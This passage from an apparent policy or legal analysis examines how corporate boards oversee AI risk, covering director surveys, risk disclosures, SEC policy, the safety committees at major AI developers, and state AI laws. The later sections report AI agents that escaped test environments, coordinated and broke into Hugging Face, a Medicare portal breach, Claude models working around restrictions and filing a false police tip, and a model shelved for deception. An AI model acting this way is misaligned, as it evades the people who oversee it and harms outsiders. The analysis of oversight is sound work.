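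| Set aside time for a full-board discussion | 62% |
| Set aside time in committee meetings | 49% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% |
| Wrote AI into committee charters | 27% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Set up an AI education plan for directors | 18% |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% |

The low figure for charters is a problem for the critics. Charters are public and cost almost nothing to amend, so a board that mainly wanted protection would probably start there. Yet more than twice as many respondents reported a full-board discussion as reported a change to a charter, which suggests that some boards do work on AI that outsiders can't see in their formal documents. The critics can reply that discussions are also recorded in the minutes, which help directors more in court than a charter does.

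Only 9 of the 146 respondents said that their boards had settled what management should measure, which counts against the optimists' view. Without agreed measures, directors will find it hard to tell whether this quarter's report is worse than the last one, or whether management has left something out. Some boards may get good figures that management chose itself, and the survey would miss them. But regular reports on a specific hazard are unlikely to be common when so few boards have decided what to measure.

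The sample is small, and the answers are directors' accounts of their own boards. NACD's 2026 survey had 192 respondents, but only members can see the results (NACD, 2026). The Conference Board, the business research group that published *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), released a rough substitute in April. Of the 130 executives it surveyed, mostly at US public companies, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% reported low or no fluency. Only 26% said their company would focus on AI education or training for the board. Andrew Jones, who wrote the report, said many companies were still working out who is responsible for oversight and how problems reach the board.

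### AI in annual reports

Far more companies warn investors about AI than report that a board committee oversees it. In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in their Form 10-K, the annual report to the SEC. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that 72% did so in filings available by August 15, 2025, and the organization's later count for the full year was 83%.

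In the August count, 38% of companies cited damage to reputation, the most common concern, usually because an AI project might fail or a customer-facing tool might go wrong. Cybersecurity came next at 20%. Forty-one companies mentioned changing regulation and 24 mentioned intellectual property. The executives in the April survey had different priorities, and 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company. The two samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that risk factors show what worries management most.

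The largest study of these passages is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues from Maastricht University. They searched more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About 26% of companies mentioned AI in the section on risks but not in the description of their business. This could be defensive drafting, though a company that makes little use of AI can still lose customers to a rival that uses it more, or fall victim to a criminal using it.

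Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from the warnings of 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time in 2024, and only as a risk. Legal and competitive risks dominated, and none of the companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. Vague, hypothetical language was common in all three groups, but this is a judgment from close reading because the researchers had no systematic way to measure it.

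Two passages they quote show the difference between a generic warning and a more specific one. Meta's filing for 2024 warned that "there can be no assurance" that AI would improve its products or benefit its business. A reader can't check this, because nothing that happens to Meta could prove it false. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, wrote that "neither the Sponsor nor any Portfolio Entity can fully validate" how AI systems turn inputs into outputs. This describes the present and could be false. An investor can ask which of the fund's companies use such systems, for which decisions, and how they test the results. But the passage is only relatively specific, since it names no system, incident or responsible person.

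Securities law should encourage specific warnings. A 1995 federal statute protects a company's forecasts from private fraud suits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them, and judges have long applied a similar doctrine called "bespeaks caution". A company that predicts growth from AI can protect that forecast by explaining what could prevent the growth. Courts generally want warnings that fit the company and the forecast, and boilerplate doesn't qualify.

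Lawyers often recommend generic warnings. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes legal teams that advise listing many general hazards, partly so that investors can't claim after a widely publicized incident that the company failed to warn them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may also discourage companies from acknowledging the technical limits of their AI. A company worried mainly about lawsuits will tend to mention AI, but in general terms.

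These warnings protect the company and its executives against investors who say they were misled. They do little for a director accused of breaching the Caremark duty, and may even hurt the director's defense. A majority of the directors must sign the annual report, and after signing a statement that AI is a material risk, they can hardly claim they were unaware of it. Investor suits and oversight suits can also end differently. Yim and colleagues note that a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over Boeing's statements about its commitment to safety, while the Delaware suit over the board's oversight of safety failed. Although risk factors are good evidence that lawyers shape what companies write about AI, they are weak evidence of why boards assign AI to committees.

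### The SEC's response

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees its deployment, if it does, and report AI's material effects on their operations and customers. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in existing disclosures and wanted ones that investors could compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two members voted against the recommendation and two abstained (Shibolet's *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations; Implications for Issuers and Boards*). SEC chair Paul Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports his view that existing rules already require companies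 to disclose material AI matters.

Atkins raised a broader objection to such rules in a February 2026 speech (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). Some SEC rules make a company explain why it has no nominating or compensation committee. He argued that companies may form one even if it doesn't suit them, because they don't want to look deficient. He wasn't discussing AI, but the same could happen if every company had to disclose whether its board oversees AI. More boards would form a committee, and some of those committees would do very little. If the rule also required companies to disclose how often management reports, and on what measures, it would be harder to satisfy just by forming a committee.

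In the same speech Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". When he voted in 2005 for the rule that put them in annual reports, he expected two or three pages on what keeps management up at night. He now suggests either a shared list of common risks that companies could refer to, or protection from liability for leaving out widely publicized events that affect most companies. The US Chamber of Commerce supports the second idea. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do (Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*). On AI, Norges Bank has the stronger argument, because shorter lists would remove some boilerplate without making companies add the specific passages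 that are missing.

The SEC is generally moving toward less disclosure. In January 2026 it invited comments on its main disclosure rules, aiming to avoid immaterial information (Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In November it proposed simplifying the rules on executive pay, which WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls the most sweeping change since 2006. However, the agency's enforcement staff are taking more interest in AI. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reported on October 30 that they were examining what AI companies tell investors, amid fears of an AI bubble. This scrutiny gives those companies a reason to be accurate in what they publish about AI, but it doesn't require them to publish more about how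 their boards oversee it.

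## Whether board monitoring reaches AI safety risk

Most companies whose boards oversee AI buy it from someone else. A chatbot may give a customer wrong information, a hiring tool may be biased, staff may paste confidential data into an outside service, or a vendor may fail. Wenger sees similar risks growing: bias, copyright infringement, cybersecurity threats, fraud and harm to reputation. A board committee can oversee most of them with familiar methods. Management can count complaints, audit a tool's decisions and check the vendor's contract, and the company can usually stop using a tool that performs badly.

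AI developers build highly capable general-purpose models, and the AI safety risk at these companies is harder to oversee. The hazard is the model's behavior, and it can appear in a test before there is any product or customer. The people harmed may have no dealings with the company.

Measurement is also less reliable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns in the filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It adds that its ability to measure whether models are aligned, meaning they behave as intended, "may decline as a result". A board committee that tracks errors, vendors and unsanctioned tools could see all of those figures improve while this problem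 got worse.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power over AI safety of any board-level body. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general lets the committee require changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

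Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. OpenAI (2024) says his research is mainly on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of machine learning. When OpenAI made the panel an independent board committee, the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Unlike most boards, the committee therefore had at least one member who could question a safety test as a specialist.

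The committee relies on the company's leaders to brief it on safety evaluations for major model releases, and those leaders also make the first decision about each release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The model goes out unless the committee intervenes, but the committee gets its information from the people it might overrule. The directors' association NACD warned boards about this kind of dependence.

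Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined it in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

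Their separation from the business makes them more independent, but oddly, it also affects who would ordinarily be sued. Directors owe the Caremark duty to the corporation they serve, so a derivative suit on behalf of the commercial company would ordinarily target that company's directors, who do not include the person best qualified to question a safety report.

### Anthropic's committee and trust

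Anthropic divides oversight among more bodies. Its board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Liddell was previously chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, according to Anthropic. The drug industry has long tested products for safety before selling them. But neither man comes from AI research, so the committee probably relies heavily on staff or outside experts to judge technical reports.

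The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees: the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the listed backgrounds give that view some support.

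At Anthropic, too, decisions about risk start with management. The company assesses the dangers of its models in documents called Risk Reports. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the safety policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it can go ahead. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) identifies one case in which the board and the trust must both approve the report, which is when the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk other developers' systems already pose. For other releases, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

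The trust has gained better access to information. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief it regularly, and the trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another route to outside review, which applies when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has heavily redacted the published report. These are real checks on management's account of the facts. The public descriptions don't make clear what information the safety and risk committee itself must receive, or how often.

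The trust's control of the board also depends on filling its seats. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust stops doing its job, few outsiders can make it, because enforcing the trust agreement requires a large stake, which a Caremark suit does not. Sharma notes that outside shareholders must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year. A tenth of the company would be worth $150 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported, but the required stake would be somewhat smaller because the threshold excludes some shares.

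Anthropic is unusually direct about the hazard in its filing, warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and stating that misaligned behavior inside the company could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls" (Nolan). The Maastricht researchers found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities in the warnings of 50 companies. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the danger. Even so, directors who sign such a document will find it hard to argue later that AI safety was not a mission-critical risk for the company.

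### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Three of the largest AI developers are huge companies with many other products, so their directors have to divide their time between AI safety and other matters. Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees content moderation, the well-being of young users, and "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures" (quoted by Wenger). But Meta's 2025 proxy statement disclosed no directors' skills or training, and little else about how the oversight works.

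Shareholders pressed Meta that year for reports on subjects such as its use of data for AI and the role of deepfakes in child exploitation. Several proposals won high support from unaffiliated shareholders, though Meta's dual-class shares masked that support in the overall vote. These harms are serious, but they mostly concern what people do with Meta's products, and a committee could deal with all of them without asking whether a model stays within its instructions.

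According to Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's responsible AI policies. At Alphabet, the Audit and Compliance Committee oversees risk generally, and in 2024 shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI to its charter. Alphabet's arrangement resembles Boeing's before its crashes, when an audit committee responsible for all risk never addressed the 737 MAX. The Alphabet committee's general remit does not show whether directors attend to AI safety.

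| Company | Board-level body | What it is known to hear about | Express power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Safety evaluations for major releases | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Regular briefings for the trust; committee's reports not public | Board and trust must approve some Risk Reports |
| Meta | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee | Content of reports not public | None known |
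| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Responsible AI policies | None known |
| Alphabet | Audit and Compliance Committee | Risk in general | None known |

OpenAI does best on the four marks of real monitoring. It has briefings on a specific hazard and a chair with the technical knowledge to question them. Anthropic has regular briefings, but they go to trustees and directors with less technical knowledge. For the other three companies, the public record doesn't show whether directors get regular reports on AI safety risk. None of the five is known to have a target like Boeing's 24 hours for reporting serious incidents to the board. Charters and filings reveal even less about whether directors act on what they learn, but several events in 2026 tested this.

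### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their testing environments weeks before the attack.

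Under the 2026 Boeing decision, much would depend on whether those warnings reached OpenAI's directors. If they did, they could well count as red flags, because they closely resembled the harm that followed, unlike most of the warnings the Boeing plaintiffs cited. If only engineers received them, the directors can't have consciously ignored them. A shareholder would then have to argue that OpenAI had no real system for informing its board, which is difficult when the company has a dedicated safety committee.

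The break-in also exposes a weakness in the design of the oversight. The committee's briefings, as OpenAI described them, concern major releases, but these agents did their damage during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations, among other matters. The committee has enough power over safety procedures to address the problem, but a board briefed on safety mainly when a model is ready to launch may learn of such problems too late.

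Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay could mean that OpenAI took months to discover the breach, in which case directors would probably not be liable. It could also mean that OpenAI knew about the breach and took months to disclose it, which would raise the question of who decided to wait and whether any director knew.

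Anthropic reported similar trouble in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, 2026). The suspension was a disruptive and specific response, so somebody at Anthropic was acting on what the company had learned, but it isn't evidence that the board was.

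OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best sign that safety tests can stop a product. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A company that only wanted to appear safe would be unlikely to have given up a major launch. But the chief executive may have made the decision under the ordinary process, without the committee using its power.

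By early December 2026, no public account had described what directors at either company were told about these four events, when they were told, or whether a board committee made any of the decisions. This doesn't prove that the directors were uninformed. The public learned how often Boeing's safety committee had met because shareholders obtained the documents and sued. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much. More may emerge from California's November 16 suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

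### Dangerous but lawful

Directors can act in a way that many people would call reckless and still might not breach the Caremark duty. This could be true even if the minutes showed that they had known for weeks that agents were escaping from their test environments and had decided to carry on testing.

Delaware courts are hardest on directors who knowingly let a company break the law, as in the Regions case, and usually leave lawful risks to the board's judgment. An AI developer can train a model that its own staff consider dangerous, test it with weak safeguards and release it early, and each step may be legal. Breaking into another company's computers is generally a crime, but the main statutes require intent. It is unsettled whose intent counts when an AI agent acts against its developer's wishes.

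Directors owe this duty to the corporation, so neither Hugging Face nor an Australian whose medical data was in the portal can sue OpenAI's directors for breaching it. Their losses matter in a derivative suit only if those losses cost OpenAI money through damages, fines or lost business. A catastrophe that harmed millions of strangers would presumably ruin the developer too, so shareholders and outsiders share an interest in preventing one. But their interests diverge when a risk is small for the company and very large for everyone else, particularly if the company stands to make a lot of money by taking it.

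Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public purpose. This legally protects directors who delay a profitable model, but it doesn't give outsiders a claim. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct.

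### Three state laws

State legislatures have begun to turn some safety promises into legal obligations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a published framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

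The argument that these laws close the gap rests on the California statute, which requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and lets the state seek a penalty if it doesn't. A promise in that framework to test models in a certain way before release thus becomes a legal duty. If directors learn that the company is skipping those tests and let it continue, a shareholder can accuse them of knowingly tolerating a violation of law, the kind of claim that survived against the Regions directors. The SolarWinds decision left room for such a claim by making an exception for duties set by statute. Incident reports also help, because they are dated, specific documents that a board will struggle to say it never needed to see.

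One argument that board monitoring does not reach AI safety risk is that developers write their own frameworks. A board can satisfy both the statute and Caremark by approving modest commitments and checking that the company meets them, however dangerous the models are. The commitments can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.2 in late April 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July 8. A developer can usually replace a commitment it finds inconvenient, provided it does so openly and before breaking it, although frequent revisions may simply mean that the company is learning.

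The reporting duties have limits too. California defines a critical safety incident largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach and the false police tip might not qualify. The fines are also small. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Mowshowitz reports, $16.8 billion for the third quarter.

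The objection that the fines are too small is the weakest of these, because shareholders in an oversight suit can seek compensation for the whole loss that a violation caused the company. Boeing's losses, for example, went far beyond its fines. The objection that companies write their own frameworks is much stronger. These laws give directors a legal reason to monitor whether the company keeps its safety promises, but the company still decides how much safety to promise.

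Illinois's audits could do more than the other requirements to change what directors learn. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the board depends mostly on management's account of its own work, and an auditor would give it a second account. If an audit finding reached the board and described a specific failure, it would be much harder to dismiss than the vague reports in the Boeing case. But the first audits are not due until 2028, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.
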